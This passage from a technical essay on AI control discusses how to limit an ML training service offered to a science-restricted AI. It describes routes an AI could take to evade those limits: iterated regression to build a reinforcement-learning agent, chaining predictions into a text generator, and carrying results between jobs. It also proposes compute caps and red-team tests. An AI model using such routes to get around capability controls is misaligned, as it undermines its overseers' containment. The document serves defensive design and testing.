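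The ban on simulated environments has a loophole as well. Suppose the AI has a table in which each row records a situation *s*, an action *a*, the immediate reward *r* and the next situation *s′*. It asks the service to predict *r* from *s* and *a*. Then it uses the predictions, Q, to calculate a new target column

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best action in the next situation has a predicted value of 5, the new target is 5.5. The AI sends the table back with this column and repeats the process. After perhaps 30 rounds, the predictions estimate the long-run value of every action, and choosing the action with the highest value gives a working agent. Each request is an ordinary regression, so a supervised-only rule would not stop it. An AI wouldn't need to know ML to think of this, because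 engineers and economists use the same method, dynamic programming, to plan over time. The service can stop it by refusing to train on the same rows with a new target more than a few times. That would still allow the check with shuffled answers.

Limiting how often the service replies also helps, and scientists lose little by it. A model that predicts the next character can write text only if each prediction goes into the next request. At one batch of predictions an hour, writing 1,000 characters would take about six weeks, while a chemist could still screen a million molecules in one batch. The limit would rule out experiments that need an answer within seconds, such as steering a chemical reaction as it happens.

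### How much computing power to allow

The AGENT4SCI agents had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours, which was enough to improve published models, so it is a reasonable starting point for the cap on one job. An H200 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ half-precision operations per second, half-precision being the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The whole job therefore provides at most

8 × 12 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations

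and real training usually gets well below that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about 1.5 million such jobs, or 2,000 years of work at two jobs a day. The newest models probably took even more.

The gap rules out training a frontier model from scratch, but that is not the only danger. The approval predictor needs almost no computing power. Small jobs also achieve more than they used to. In 2019 OpenAI at first declined to release GPT-2 in full because of the risk of misuse. Nanochat, a program for training small chat models that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2025, produced a slightly better model in about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which have the same peak speed as H200s. Whenever someone finds a faster training method, the same cap on operations allows a better model.

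Fine-tuning a pretrained model needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, so the curated library matters as much as the cap. The library should contain no general language models, and the service should keep some specialised models frozen. The UK's AISI found that filtering the pretraining data of protein models removes risky abilities effectively and selectively, but warns that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. The service can still use a frozen protein model to turn sequences into numbers and train a small predictor on them, as Guan and colleagues did.

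Small jobs can also add up to a lot of computation. One eight-GPU machine running all year could perform up to 2.5 × 10²³ operations, not far below the 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The designer should cap the yearly total and require every job to start from scratch or from a library model, never from the result of an earlier job. The AI could still carry some information forward by using one model's predictions as training answers for the next, though the limits on data sources would block most of this.

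These caps would restrict large biological models most. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, much as text models learn by predicting words, and the largest need huge amounts of data and computing power. Training ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to roughly 3,000 of these jobs. Smaller chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as strings of letters, would fit within a single job, but a strict ban on text would exclude them unless the service checked that each string described a real molecule.

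A cap on model size would divide models in a similar way. A cap of 100 million weights would allow nnU-Net (around 30 million) and many chemical models, but not GPT-2 (1.5 billion) or the widely used 650-million-weight version of the protein model ESM-2.

A designer could cap computing power differently for different kinds of data. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The designer of a biology service would probably do the opposite and allow more computing power for registered protein data than for tables of unknown content.

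### Trying to order a forbidden model

The designer can test the limits by hiring people to try to break them. The audit for ML knowledge examined the AI with the service switched off. This test leaves the service on to find out what the AI and the service can do together.

The testers should write a list of forbidden models, such as an approval predictor, a text generator and an agent that plays a simple game. An unrestricted AI that knows ML thoroughly then tries to obtain each one through the normal request form. If it fails, a science-restricted AI will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the testers can give the science-restricted AI the same goal to see whether the missing knowledge makes a difference.

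Testers can score the results by simple baseline strength, replacing the published model with the best model an expert could build without limits. The gain in power is the score with the service minus the score without it. Testers should also record how many jobs and how much computing power each success took. Suppose the unrestricted AI can build a good approval predictor from 300 rows in one job, but needs 40 jobs to build a text generator that produces readable text. A cap of 20 jobs on related data would probably stop the text generator, but only control over the data sources could stop the approval predictor.

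The testers should also run a wider check, in which the science-restricted AI attempts tasks unrelated to science, such as persuading a person or finding its way through an unfamiliar computer system, once with the service and once without. Any improvement with the service is a warning, even if nobody can tell which model caused it. The designer should repeat both tests whenever the library changes or the service adds a faster training method, because the same limits may then allow more than they did before.
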